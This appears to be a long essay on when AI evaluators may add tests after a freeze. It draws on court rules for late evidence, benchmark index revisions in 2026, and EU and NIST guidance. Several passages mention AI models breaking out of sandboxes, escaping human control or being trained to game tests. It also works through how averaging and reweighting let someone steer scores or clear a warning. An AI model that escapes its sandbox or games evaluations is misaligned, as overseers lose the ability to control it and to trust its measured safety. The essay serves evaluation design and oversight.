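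The court narrowed the first of these in August 2026. Previously, a party could point to a ruling that differed from its own proposal. Now the ruling must differ from both sides' proposals, as the Northern District of California's *Seeking Public Comment on Proposed Changes to Patent Local Rules* had explained earlier that year. Suppose the patent owner says "threshold" means a fixed voltage, and the accused company says it means a fixed current. If the judge agrees with the company, the owner can no longer use the ruling to justify new contentions, because it had notice of that possibility. If the judge chooses a third meaning, either side may have a good reason to change its case.

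### The Yugoslavia tribunal

Mistakes about late evidence are more serious in a criminal court, where they can convict an innocent person or free a guilty one. At the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a United Nations court that tried crimes from the wars of the 1990s, Rule 65 *ter* required prosecutors to list their witnesses and exhibits before the trial and summarize each witness's evidence. Rule 73 *bis* allowed the judges to limit the number of prosecution witnesses and the time for hearing them. Prosecutors could ask the judges to revise those limits during the trial if the interests of justice required it.

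In *Prosecutor v. Popović*, a case about the Srebrenica massacre, the trial judges let prosecutors add material from their questioning of one of the accused, Ljubomir Borovčanin. The tribunal's appeal judges upheld this in December 2007. To add an exhibit, prosecutors had to show good cause, and the exhibit had to be relevant and important enough to justify adding it late.

Eight months earlier, in *Prosecutor v. Milutinović*, the appeal judges had upheld the trial judges' refusal to let prosecutors add Wesley Clark as a witness. Clark was the American general who had commanded NATO's forces during the Kosovo war. The US government would let him testify only under conditions that restricted what the defence could ask, and the trial judges refused because the defence would not have been able to test his evidence properly. More notice would not have solved that problem, however important his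 testimony was.

### England's three-stage test

English judges ask similar questions in a fixed order. If a party misses the deadline for serving a witness statement, it needs the court's permission to call that witness. In *Denton v TH White* (2014), the Court of Appeal set out three stages for deciding whether to excuse such a failure:

1. How serious and significant was the breach?
2. Why did it happen?
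3. What would be just in all the circumstances?

If the breach was neither serious nor significant, the judge will usually excuse it without spending long on the other two stages. A party that commits a serious breach without a good reason doesn't automatically lose, because the judge still has to consider everything else at the third stage. The majority gave particular weight at that stage to running cases efficiently and enforcing the rules. Lord Justice Jackson thought these two considerations should count no more than any others.

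The claimants in *Denton* served six more witness statements only weeks before a ten-day trial. The trial judge allowed the statements and postponed the trial. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision because the breach was serious, there was no good reason for it and it had made everyone lose the trial date. In another case it decided at the same time, the court excused a party that filed its budget for legal costs 45 minutes late.

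Under the American approach in Meyers's case, a postponement is a way to repair the harm caused by late evidence, whereas in *Denton* the postponement was a large part of the harm. The length of the delay partly explains the difference, since Meyers's two witnesses would have needed only a few days. The English judges also warned lawyers not to exploit an opponent's small mistakes, and said that those who unreasonably opposed an extension could face heavy costs.

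### Evidence that works only as a surprise

Under *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, American parties need not disclose evidence that they would use "solely for impeachment", which means discrediting what a witness says. Suppose a man claims that he can no longer lift his arm, and the defendant has a video of him loading a van. Showing him the video before the trial would defeat its purpose, because he could adjust his story to fit it, perhaps by saying that he has good days and bad days.

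The word "solely" limits the exception. In *Chiasson v. Zapata Gulf Marine* (1993), a company secretly filmed an injured worker's daily activities and withheld the film until the trial. A federal appeals court ruled that the company should have disclosed it. The exception didn't apply because the film, which could cast doubt on the worker's testimony, was also direct evidence of how serious the injury was.

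Held-out tests rest on the same reasoning, because a warning would let developers train for them. The analogy works best when the held-out set checks a claim someone has already made. For example, Epoch AI compares scores on FrontierMath problems whose solutions OpenAI has with scores on problems whose solutions it doesn't have. A much lower score on the second group would make the public score less believable.

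But many held-out sets provide the main score, which makes them closer to the film in *Chiasson*, because they measure the ability itself as well as test a claim about it. Under the courts' rule, an evaluator would have to disclose them. Evaluators have a stronger reason than lawyers for secrecy, because disclosing the questions can change a model's score, whereas disclosing the film couldn't change what the worker had already done.

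Impeachment evidence also stays secret only until a lawyer uses it in court. The other side then sees it and can challenge it. If an evaluator never reveals the test items, a developer can't challenge them, although there are options between a public test and a permanently secret one.

### What carries over to AI tests

Most of the questions courts ask about late evidence can also be asked about a late test. These include why the test wasn't in the original battery, how quickly the person proposing it acted after discovering the need for it, who it would harm, and whether anything could repair that harm.

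O2 Micro's case shows why dates matter for the first two. A data sheet showed what the company could have known and when, and its lawyers said they had been busy but didn't explain how that work related to the new theory. An evaluator can answer the same questions by logging when someone first reported a fault and what work followed. Epoch AI would do well on diligence for its FrontierMath revision, since it warned users about the errors a month before it had corrected scores.

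California's new rule on unexpected rulings suggests a way to check claims of surprise. If a developer warned before the freeze that a test was almost saturated, the organiser can hardly claim to be surprised by its saturation three months later. The organiser can reasonably claim surprise if every model finds a shortcut through the task that nobody foresaw.

A late test can harm a developer much as late evidence can harm the opposing party. The test may contain errors that nobody has had time to find, or depend on software that one developer already uses and its rivals don't. Extra time and equal access can fix some of these problems, but the developer then has some responsibility too. A company that has three weeks to inspect a new test and doesn't do so is in much the same position as the housing association.

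Restrictions like those on Wesley Clark's testimony are harder to fix. If neither the developer nor an independent expert may inspect the late test, more notice won't help the developer challenge a wrong answer key.

The separate duty to update is also worth borrowing. An organiser could be required to report a late result even if it doesn't count towards a ranking. Readers would learn the result, and the winner would still depend on the tests everyone had agreed to.

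### Where the analogy fails

The biggest difference between a court case and an AI evaluation is that a litigant can't change the past after reading the other side's list. Three more weeks would have helped the housing association prepare questions for Sweeney and Milgram, but it couldn't have changed how it had treated earlier applicants. A developer with three more weeks can train its model on tasks similar to the added tests. Postponing an AI evaluation to give the developer time to prepare may therefore make the results less reliable as evidence, even though a postponement fixes the harm in court.

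An evaluator can get closer to the court's position by securing a fixed copy of the model before announcing the new test. The developer can then use the extra time to look for mistakes in the test, and the evaluator can run the test on the model as it was before the announcement. This works less well for a company's private models, because outsiders may have to rely on the company to keep the copy unchanged.

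What a court is examining can also change during a lawsuit. Witnesses can change their stories, which is why the impeachment exception exists. A company accused of infringing a patent can redesign its product, although this doesn't undo its past sales. A developer that changes a model after a safety test may be fixing a real danger, which is desirable, but the evaluator then needs fresh tests to find out whether the fix works more generally.

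Courts also worry less about selection than evaluators should, because each side in a lawsuit is expected to pick the evidence that helps it, and the opponent picks evidence for the other side. A test battery, by contrast, is supposed to be a fair sample of what a model can do. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests, keeps the five on which its model scored best, gives its rivals months of notice and offers a plausible reason for each choice. The developer might satisfy the Third Circuit on surprise, cure and disruption, but the score would still be inflated. By considering bad faith, a court might catch a developer that did this deliberately, but not one that sincerely believed the five were the best tests.

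The truck drivers' case would be a poor model for correcting tests, because an evaluator's duty to measure accurately matters more than rewarding the critic. The judge thought it unfair for one side to improve its report with the other side's criticism. A fair lawsuit needs some protection for an opponent who has done the work of finding flaws. But when OpenAI found broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark's users stood to gain if its owner repaired them, regardless of who had found the faults.

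Most lawsuits get only one trial, so a judge who excludes a witness may never get a chance to hear that person. Evaluators can often wait for another round. An organiser can leave a promising new test out of this month's ranking and include it next month with little harm to anyone. For routine rankings, evaluators can therefore be stricter about late additions than the court that heard Meyers's appeal.

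### When the late evidence shows danger

Excluding late evidence makes more sense in an ordinary civil case than in a safety evaluation. If O2 Micro's lawyers are slow, O2 Micro loses, which is harsh but gives other parties a reason to be prompt. Ignoring a dangerous ability because an evaluator was slow to add the test that revealed it mostly harms people who had nothing to do with the delay.

Suppose an evaluator thinks of a new biological test in February, does nothing until May and then finds that a model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. Under the standard in O2 Micro's case, the unexplained three-month delay could be enough to exclude the result. The evaluator deserves criticism, but the delay does not make the model less dangerous.

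The courts' milder penalties fit this case better. Under Rule 37, a judge can admit the evidence, make the late party pay the expenses its delay caused and tell the jury about the delay. Similarly, an evaluation body could act on the result, publish the reason for the delay and pay for another laboratory to repeat the test. The developer could still dispute the method. If the result turned out to be wrong, the main harm would be a delayed release.

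The argument from danger doesn't help a developer that wants to add a late test showing that its model is safe. Leaving the test out may delay a product, but relying on it could lead to the release of a harmful one. The factors courts use don't automatically favor the more cautious choice, because a civil court usually treats a wrong decision as equally bad whichever side it favors.

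## When is adding a test after the freeze justified?

A new test can usually wait until a ranking's next round, but sometimes has to be added sooner for a safety decision. In both cases, someone has to judge whether the late test fills a real gap or just produces a convenient result. That can be hard, as the company Artificial Analysis showed in September 2026, when it revised its Intelligence Index twice within days of a major launch.

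### Two revisions in one week

The index is a weighted average of test scores. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, when the index was at version 4.1.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 the next day, and version 4.3 followed on 7 September.

| Version | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 61 | 66 | 5 |
| 4.2 | 55 | 57 | 2 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 | 0 |

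Fable 5.1 lost 13 points and Astra lost eight, although neither model had changed.

Artificial Analysis added two tests in version 4.2 of its index because it wanted harder and more realistic tasks. AA-Briefcase is its own test of long office projects, and in GDP.pdf, models answer questions about 4,592 pages of professional documents. It dropped the science test GPQA Diamond, which it considered saturated. To make the index harder to train for, it also raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%, about double the earlier share.

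Artificial Analysis had been preparing most of these changes for version 5. It said that it had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable through recent launches, but that the field was now moving so fast that it needed an interim update immediately. In version 4.3, it replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA, which tests work across several business applications, and moved from Terminal-Bench 2.1 to the harder 4.0. It said each change in the two versions was justified on its own merits.

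The chief executive of Artificial Analysis said that the company timed the revision of its index in response to results it had not yet published, so the people who chose the timing had seen scores that the public had not. He denied that investors had influenced the changes. One of those investors is Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, which disclosed his investment in its article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

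Nothing in the published changes contradicts his denial. But a company under no outside pressure can still revise a test because the results look wrong. Users had complained that version 4.1.1 rated Astra no higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra had scored well above Sol, Artificial Analysis might have kept the old index until version 5. Revising an index only after a surprising result, like auditing only a model's surprising failures, misses faults that inflate popular models' scores.

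The company's policy of holding back updates during launches was sensible, because it meant that models released close together were scored on the same tests. Dropping the policy the day after a launch undid much of its benefit. If the company had announced in August the date on which the index would change, nobody could have suspected it of choosing the date to suit a result.

### What changed besides the new tests

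Version 5.0 came out in October. The table shows each test's percentage of the index, based on the weights Artificial Analysis published in June 2026 and the version history it keeps with its methodology.

| Test | What it covers | 4.1 and 4.1.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Tasks from 44 occupations | 20 | 10 | 10 | – |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
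| τ³-Banking | Banking service | 14 | 5 | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AA-Omniscience | Knowledge and hallucination | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 8 | 10 | 10 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 6 | – | – | – |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 6 | 5 | 5 | – |
| CritPt | Physics research problems | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
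| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | – | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| GDP.pdf | Professional documents | – | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Business applications | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source code | – | – | – | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific command-line work | – | – | – | 15 |

By October, the index had dropped or changed every test it contained in August. Four remained in changed form: new versions of Terminal-Bench, CritPt and AA-Omniscience, and a selection of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam instead of the full test.

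Changes to the older tests' weights mattered as much as the new tests. In version 4.2, the two new tests made up 25% of the index, but 34% of the weight moved in total. The weight of GDPval-AA, for example, fell from 20% to 10%. In an analysis published on 9 September 2026, Artificial Analysis rated Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on that test, using a chess-style rating, so halving the test's weight helped Astra.

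The new tests didn't all favour OpenAI. Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 7 points on GDP.pdf, which is worth 0.7 points on the index at a weight of 10%, but Fable 5.1 was ahead on AA-Briefcase. Most of the three-point shift between the two models in version 4.2 therefore probably came from the new weights and corrections to the grading of older tests. Checking only whether the added tests were good would have missed these changes.

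### How far one replacement can move a lead

When an owner replaces one test with another of the same weight, the effect on model A's lead over model B is:

Change in A's lead = weight × (A's lead on the new test − A's lead on the old test)

The difference in brackets is the swing. If A was 10 points behind on the old test and is 10 points ahead on the new one, the swing is 20 points.

| Weight of the test | 10-point swing | 20-point swing | 40-point swing |
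|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |

AutomationBench-AA made up 5% of the index, so it could have closed Fable 5.1's two-point lead alone only with an unlikely 40-point swing. Terminal-Bench made up 10%. Astra scored 59.1% on the new version and Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%, a difference worth 0.7 points on the index. Together the two replaced tests made up 15% of the index, so closing a two-point gap required an average swing of about 13 points. Because the published scores are whole numbers, the true change in the gap could have been anywhere from almost nothing to nearly four points.

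The banking test had a weight of 14% in August and 5% when it was replaced. Replacing it in August would have moved the scores almost three times as far. The effect of a replacement therefore depends on any earlier reweighting, so readers should look at a series of amendments together.

An evaluation's owner can also change scores without adding a test. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis changed the models that grade three of its tests and updated the banking test. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, more than the gap between Fable 5.1 and Astra in version 4.2. If a freeze bans late tests but allows late changes of grader, scores can still change substantially.

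The metric for a new test matters too. On AutomationBench-AA, a model gets partial credit for each objective it completes, but nothing for a task in which it breaks a rule. By this measure, Astra is only slightly ahead of Grok 4.6, with 68.5% to 66.7%. Astra completes 41.6% of tasks in full, compared with 32.1% for Fable 5.1, the nearest rival that Artificial Analysis names. Artificial Analysis uses the partial-credit score in the index and reports the share of tasks completed in full separately.

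### Averages and rules that every test must be passed

In an average, a good result on one test makes up for a bad result on another. If an organiser adds one test to n equally weighted tests, A's lead becomes:

New lead = (n × old lead + lead on the added test) ÷ (n + 1)

Suppose model A leads model B by 2 points on an average of nine tests. If B wins a tenth test by 18 points, their averages become equal. If A wins it by more than 2 points, A's lead grows. Anyone who can pick the added test after seeing the results can therefore choose which model it favours.

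A safety clearance may instead require the model to pass every test. An added test can then only turn a pass into a fail, so the developer loses its main reason for adding tests the model is likely to pass. Someone who wants to block the model could still add tests it is likely to fail.

An added test can make an evaluation easier to pass if a good result can offset a bad one. Suppose an evaluator averages four danger scores of 70, 40, 50 and 60, and issues a warning if the average is 50 or higher. The average is 55, so the evaluator issues a warning. If the developer persuades the evaluator to add a fifth test on which the model scores 20, the average falls to 48 and the warning goes away, although the model is just as dangerous. Replacing a test the model fails with one it passes would have the same effect. Evaluators who require a model to pass every test should therefore ask for much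 stronger reasons to remove a test than to add one.

The cost of an every-test rule is false alarms. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of failing each test by bad luck, and the tests are independent, then:

Chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95^k

If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 5% with one test, 23% with five, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. Real tests overlap, so the true figures would be lower, but they still rise with every added test.

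An evaluator could compensate by making each test harder to fail. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% with ten tests, each test may give one only about 0.5% of the time. But a stricter standard misses more real dangers. Suppose scores vary along a bell curve and a dangerous model scores 2.5 standard deviations above a harmless one. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch the dangerous model about 80% of the time, but a test with a 0.5% rate only about 47% of the time.

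Repeating a failed test on fresh questions works better. If a model counts as failing only when it does badly both times, the false-alarm rate per test drops to 0.25%, and the chance of at least one false alarm across ten tests is about 2.5%. In the same example, the evaluator would still catch the dangerous model about 65% of the time. The extra work is small because only models that do badly the first time take the test again.

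Similar arithmetic applies within a single test. GDP.pdf has 1,275 marking criteria for 100 tasks, or nearly 13 per task, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets all of that task's criteria. If a model had a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would get credit for roughly 26% of the tasks. One more criterion per task would reduce that to about 23%. A low score on such a test can therefore result from the number of criteria as much as from poor work.

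### The case for an open list in safety testing

Evaluators who test for danger can't simply finish their list of tests and close it, because they don't know all the dangers. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe how a typical safety evaluation works:

1. The evaluators list the ways in which a model could cause harm.
2. For each one, they design a safe substitute task that should show whether the model has the necessary ability.
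3. They try to get the model to do the task.
4. If it succeeds, they take some action, such as blocking the release.

If the model fails every task, the evaluators conclude that it is probably safe. Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute point out that this conclusion assumes that the list of threats includes every serious one, that a model that can't do the substitute tasks can't do the real harm either, and that the evaluators got the best performance out of the model.

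They think experts may be able to justify assuming that the list is complete for misuse by people, although hostile states with large resources make this harder. They are more doubtful about AI systems that act on their own, because such a system may find a route to harm that no person has thought of, or a way to do the harm without the ability that the substitute task measures. Under a strict freeze, evaluators would in effect be assuming that they had thought of everything by a certain date.

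Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify their assumptions, and outside experts to review the justifications. Published assumptions would also make it easier to judge whether a late test is justified. Suppose a developer has cleared a model on the assumption that nobody could make a certain toxin without skill in a difficult laboratory step. If a researcher then finds a way round that step, the clearance is no longer justified, and the evaluator needs a new test even after the freeze. Without a written assumption, the developer and the evaluator could argue for weeks about whether the discovery mattered.

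They also argue that regulators should stop development if a developer can't justify its assumptions. They say nobody can yet justify many of these assumptions. The proposal could therefore stop a great deal of work that most governments currently allow. But someone who rejects it can still accept the narrower point that a list of threats may be incomplete.

### The case against unlimited additions

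The most obvious reason to limit late tests is that they can raise false alarms. A critic who can add any number of tests will eventually find one that the model fails, and a reader who hears only about that failure can't tell whether it is a real warning.

Adding tests also takes time from other work. Evaluators often have only a few weeks with a model, and if they spend those weeks on ten quick tests that outsiders suggested, they may not finish one careful test. If the list of tests keeps growing, the developer has less reason to cooperate, because passing the current tests brings it no closer to a decision.

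Evaluators can respond to new threats without letting every new idea delay a decision if the consequences of a late test depend on why it was added. A failure on a test for a documented new threat could pause the release while someone else repeats the test. A late test that wasn't prompted by a particular discovery could be added to the next round, with its result published in the meantime but not counted.

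As with the original battery, evaluators should fix what counts as a failure before they run a late test.

### Triggers and amendment logs

Evaluators can plan for some amendments by writing down a trigger, an event that will lead to a particular change. For a saturated test, the rule might be that once models from three developers score above 95%, the owner will retire the test at the next scheduled revision and replace it with the first test on a reserve list. The owner then has no choice to make after seeing the scores. Artificial Analysis was already preparing its version 5 tests, so it could have published a reserve list.

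Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) used a simple version of this in *Auditing the Audit*. They tested whether five safety benchmarks measure what they are meant to by editing the questions and seeing whether two models' scores changed when they should. They planned a human check of the edits, and committed in the plan to renaming their measure and withdrawing the broader claim if they didn't do it. They dropped the check, so they renamed the measure and withdrew the claim. Without that commitment, they could have kept the claim and found an excuse for the missing evidence.

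Li and colleagues registered their plan on 19 April 2026 and amended it three days later. After registering, they found two faults in their scoring, one of which they had created while repairing another. They labelled everything they did from then on as exploratory. Fixing the software changed the verdict on seven of their ten results, so the repairs were clearly necessary, but readers should know that the final method came after the first results. None of the ten results could count as confirmatory, because two of the six checks they required for that label weren't yet in operation.

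A good log adds unplanned amendments without changing the original text. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Amogh Singh (2026) examined claims that a compressed model (one made smaller so that it is cheaper to run) performs as well as the original. Each frozen file has a section for dated amendments. Singh records every change there, never edits the original text, and notes whether anyone had looked at the results before deciding on the change.

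One amendment shows why this is useful. The plan set a margin of 2 percentage points for deciding whether a test was large enough to support a claim, and said Singh would also use a claim's own margin if it stated one. Singh first took this to allow a different margin for each claim, which raised the number of claims with too small a test from one to five. Another ruling reduced the number to four, and that figure stayed public for ten days. On 31 July, Singh withdrew the first reading because none of the sources had stated a margin, and the number returned to one out of 11 claims. The original wording, both readings and the dates are available, so readers can see that the correction followed the plan, even though it came after the results.

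Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, rescored saved answers from several models under different rules and logged 147 amendments. In one comparison of two methods for finding related facts in documents, one method led by 0.031 under the original answer key and trailed by 0.005 under a corrected key, though the second difference could be due to chance. They kept the predictions that failed, including one that their software would trace at least 99% of deliberately planted faults to the right place, when it traced 98.19%. They also say which choices they made after the freeze, including the tolerance for calling two methods equivalent.

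This is admirably open, but few readers will work through 147 amendments. Lu and colleagues provide a summary sheet with a line for each, and mention the amendments that affect a hypothesis where they discuss that hypothesis. They also seem to have frozen some details too early, since they made so many amendments. An evaluator can avoid this by freezing the choices that could change the verdict and leaving routine ones, such as file names, out of the plan.

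### Six questions about a late test

These cases and the courts' approach to late evidence suggest six questions to ask about any late addition. The table applies them to the September revisions.

| Question | Best answer | Artificial Analysis in September |
|---|---|---|
| What new information prompted it? | A fact that nobody could have had at the freeze | A saturated test, the pace of new releases and unpublished results |
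| Did the proposer act promptly? | Yes, and a log shows the dates | It had worked on version 5 for months and held updates back |
| Who had seen results? | Nobody who chose the test or its weight | The company had |
| Who gains? | No particular developer, or one with no say in the change | Astra gained on Fable 5.1 both times |
| Will every model take it? | Yes, under the same conditions | It published new scores for the leading models |
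| Can readers see both versions? | Yes, side by side | It published the weights and a log, but announced only the new scores |

In a ranking, the most important question is who had seen results, because choosing a test without knowing its effect removes most of the danger. Knowing who gains can't show whether an addition is justified, since every real correction helps somebody, but it should affect how much proof the organiser has to give. Readers can reasonably expect a better explanation for an addition that puts a new model in first place than for one that leaves the top of the ranking unchanged.

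For a safety decision, new information matters most. An evaluator who has seen a model do something alarming should test for it, even though the idea for the test came from the results. The remaining questions then help decide how far to trust the new test and whether somebody else should repeat it.

By these standards, the revisions were reasonable improvements but poorly timed. More private questions and harder tasks make an index better, and Artificial Analysis published enough for outsiders to do the calculations themselves. But it didn't need to change the official ranking that week. It could have kept version 4.1.1 as the official index for Fable 5.1 and Astra, published version 4.2 beside it as a preview, and switched to the new version on a date announced in advance. Readers would have learned just as quickly that Astra did better on the new tests.

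### Four late additions

An incident can justify adding a test after the freeze. Suppose that when models broke out of a sandbox in July 2026, an evaluator was about to clear a different model and had no test for break-outs. The incident is new evidence that the danger is real, so the evaluator should add a test before deciding. The evaluator should write down what counts as a break-out, build several test situations, and use them to test every model awaiting clearance. The situations should differ from the original incident, because developers will have read about it and may have trained their models to avoid that particular escape route.

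If a model fails the added test, the evaluator should delay the model's release and repeat the test on fresh situations. A pass is only modestly reassuring, because nobody knows how many dangerous models the new test would miss. The evaluator should also run the test on models already in use. If the evaluation is a general ranking, the same test can wait for the next round.

**Replacing a saturated test** is a good reason to change a battery, but almost never an urgent one. Suppose the best models are within two points of each other on GPQA Diamond. At its August weight of 6%, the test could change the lead between them by at most 0.12 points, so keeping it for another month would have done very little harm. It does take up weight that a better test could use, and it would shrink a five-point lead on the other 94% of the index to about 4.7 points overall.

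The owner should therefore replace the test at a scheduled revision. Ideally, the owner picks the new test and its weight before running the current leading models on it, then does a linking run. Running the old test outside the index can still be useful, because people would notice if a later model did unexpectedly badly on it. When Artificial Analysis removed the saturated test IFBench in June, it said it would keep running the test on new models.

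**A developer's favoured benchmark.** Developers build some good tests. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis helped Google DeepMind launch a benchmark for office work with complex visual files. Suppose Google asked to add it to the index after seeing its own model come first. The organiser should refuse to add it to the current round, because Google would have seen the results, would gain from the change, and could have proposed the benchmark earlier.

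The organiser could accept the benchmark for a later round if someone other than Google writes and holds new questions, every developer gets the same access to the examples, and the organiser sets the benchmark's weight without looking at the scores. The organiser should also publish the index with and without the benchmark for a while, so that readers can see whether the order at the top depends on including it.

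A developer's connection with a test doesn't guarantee that its models will do well on it. Artificial Analysis adapted GDPval-AA from a dataset made by OpenAI, but Astra did worse on it than the model it replaced. This may be partly because Astra took only 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1.

In safety testing, an evaluator should readily accept a test that a developer proposes after the freeze if the developer's own model fails it. If the model passes, the evaluator can publish the result but shouldn't let it cancel a failure on another test.

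An evaluator can justifiably add a reworded version of a public test after the freeze to check whether a model has memorised the original. Writing the new questions late helps, because developers could not have trained the model on questions that didn't exist yet. The evaluator should still decide in advance how to reword the questions, how many to use, and how large a drop in score would matter.

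The number of questions needs some thought. Singh gives a formula for showing that two sets of results differ by less than a chosen margin. He derived it for two models that answer the same questions, but it also works for one model that answers two equally difficult versions of each question:

Questions needed ≈ 6.2 × d ÷ m²

Here d is the share of questions on which the model gets one version right and the other wrong, and m is the largest difference the evaluator is willing to ignore. The formula gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of ruling out a difference larger than m, if the model truly does equally well on both versions. If d is 20% and m is 5 percentage points, the evaluator needs about 500 questions. With 100 questions, the evaluator could rule out only differences of more than about 11 points, so a lot of memorisation could go undetected.

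Every ranked model should take the variants, including models that nobody suspects. If the evaluator planned the check before the freeze and said how it would affect the score, the result can count in the current ranking. Otherwise, the evaluator should publish it as exploratory next to the original score and add the check to the plan for the next round. A safety clearance is different. If a model passed a test for dangerous behaviour but then fails reworded versions of the same questions, the evaluator no longer has good evidence that it is safe, and should withhold the clearance until the model passes a fresh test.

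## Who may change the tests, and what do current rules require?

In AI evaluation, the developer or the benchmark's owner usually decides whether to accept a test proposed late, and few rules limit that decision. The EU has some of the most detailed rules, but they don't require developers to freeze their tests. Official guidance for evaluators recommends planning tests in advance, but it is voluntary.

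### What the EU asks of developers

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic" risks, such as a model escaping human control or helping people make biological weapons. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail how a company can meet this obligation.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code is voluntary. A company can decline to sign it and show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

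A company that signs the Code must write a safety framework describing how it will assess and reduce these risks. The company must decide some parts of its testing in the framework but can leave others open.

| Part of the testing | What the Code requires |
|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Measurable levels of risk, defined and justified in the framework |
| When to test during development | "Trigger points", such as an amount of training compute, described and justified in the framework |
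| Which tests to run | State-of-the-art methods, including open-ended testing, but no list fixed in advance |
| Changes to the framework | A log of what changed and why, with a version number and date |
| Results | All results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |

The Code's closest equivalent to a freeze is its deadline for the framework. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. A body outside the company therefore holds a dated copy of the framework's thresholds.

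But the company can still update the framework. If a model scores worryingly high, the company could raise the threshold, justify the change in the log and send the new version to the AI Office. The office could compare the two versions and challenge the company's reason, but the Code doesn't make the company wait until its next model to use the new threshold.

A strict freeze on tests would conflict with the Code, because signatories have to look for unexpected behaviour. They must also update their report on a model if new developments seriously undermine the tests they relied on. For their most capable models, they generally have to update the report every six months. If they deliberately change a model in a way that calls for a new assessment, they have to finish it before releasing the change.

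The duty to report all relevant results addresses selective reporting better than any freeze in the Code does. A company that ran 20 biological tests couldn't report only the five with the lowest scores if the other 15 also helped to show the risk. The company first judges which results are relevant, but it must keep a description of its evaluations and their results for ten years and give it to the AI Office on request.

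The Code gives companies more room to choose convenient benchmarks in its exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. A company can skip independent outside evaluation if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on every relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from negligible differences. Running more benchmarks makes this condition harder to meet. If the new model scores lower on three benchmarks and clearly higher on a fourth, a company that considers only the first three relevant could still meet this condition. Naming the benchmarks in the framework before training would prevent this, but the Code doesn't require it.

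Samwald and colleagues also address the risk of test questions leaking through the developer's servers. Signatories may not store or analyse outside evaluators' inputs to the model, or its outputs, without the evaluators' permission. This lets evaluators keep a test secret for later use, provided the developer complies.

### Guidance for evaluators

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents AI 800-2, a guide that the agency published as a draft in January 2026 and opened to public comment until 31 March. Researchers at Princeton University, commenting on the draft, describe its first two practices as defining an evaluation's objectives and selecting benchmarks that meet them. This order is sensible because an evaluator who writes down the objective first has less freedom to find a purpose for whichever test gave the best result. But the guide is voluntary,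 so it can't require evaluators to keep their choice of benchmarks fixed.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance that builds on NIST's draft. It calls preregistration best practice in its glossary but leaves it out of its step-by-step instructions. It is more specific about recording changes:

- Evaluators should give each version of a test a three-part number. The first part changes for a major redesign, the second for an addition or adjustment, and the third for a bug fix.
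- When they refine prompts or scoring rules, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.
- They should label each log to show whether it comes from debugging, development or the final test.

The last of these makes it harder to present a lucky practice run as the official result. The version number is less informative because it describes the kind of change but not its size, as FrontierMath's corrections showed.

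The UK's AI Security Institute says it preregisters its evaluations. Its plans cover the methods, the scoring and the headline claims it expects to make, and its research directors and outside advisers can comment before testing starts. The reasons it gives are mostly practical. Planning leaves less work for a short testing period, gives reviewers more time and ensures that the team agrees on what the report will look like.

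These are good reasons, but if only the institute sees a plan, outsiders can't be sure it didn't change the tests to suit the results. The institute doesn't commit to publishing its plans or say who may approve changes to them. It also doesn't bind developers, who can use whatever tests they like in their own evaluations.

Two sets of voluntary recommendations from 2025 cover related topics. *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations*, by Paskov and colleagues, published by the research organisation RAND, collects practices for designing, running and documenting evaluations so that the results are valid and others can reproduce them. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin and colleagues, proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. A reporting standard helps readers check how a developer ran a test, but even a thorough report written afterwards can't by itself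 prove when the developer chose the test.

### Company policies fix thresholds, not lists of tests

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that names dangerous abilities and the precautions each ability requires. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the versions in force in November 2025: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0. Anthropic fully rewrote its policy as version 3.0 in February 2026.

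The 2025 policies mostly define thresholds in words. For example, a model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it could give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological threat. The policies describe how the companies will test for such abilities, but none sets a complete list of tests and passing scores that the company must use for every model.

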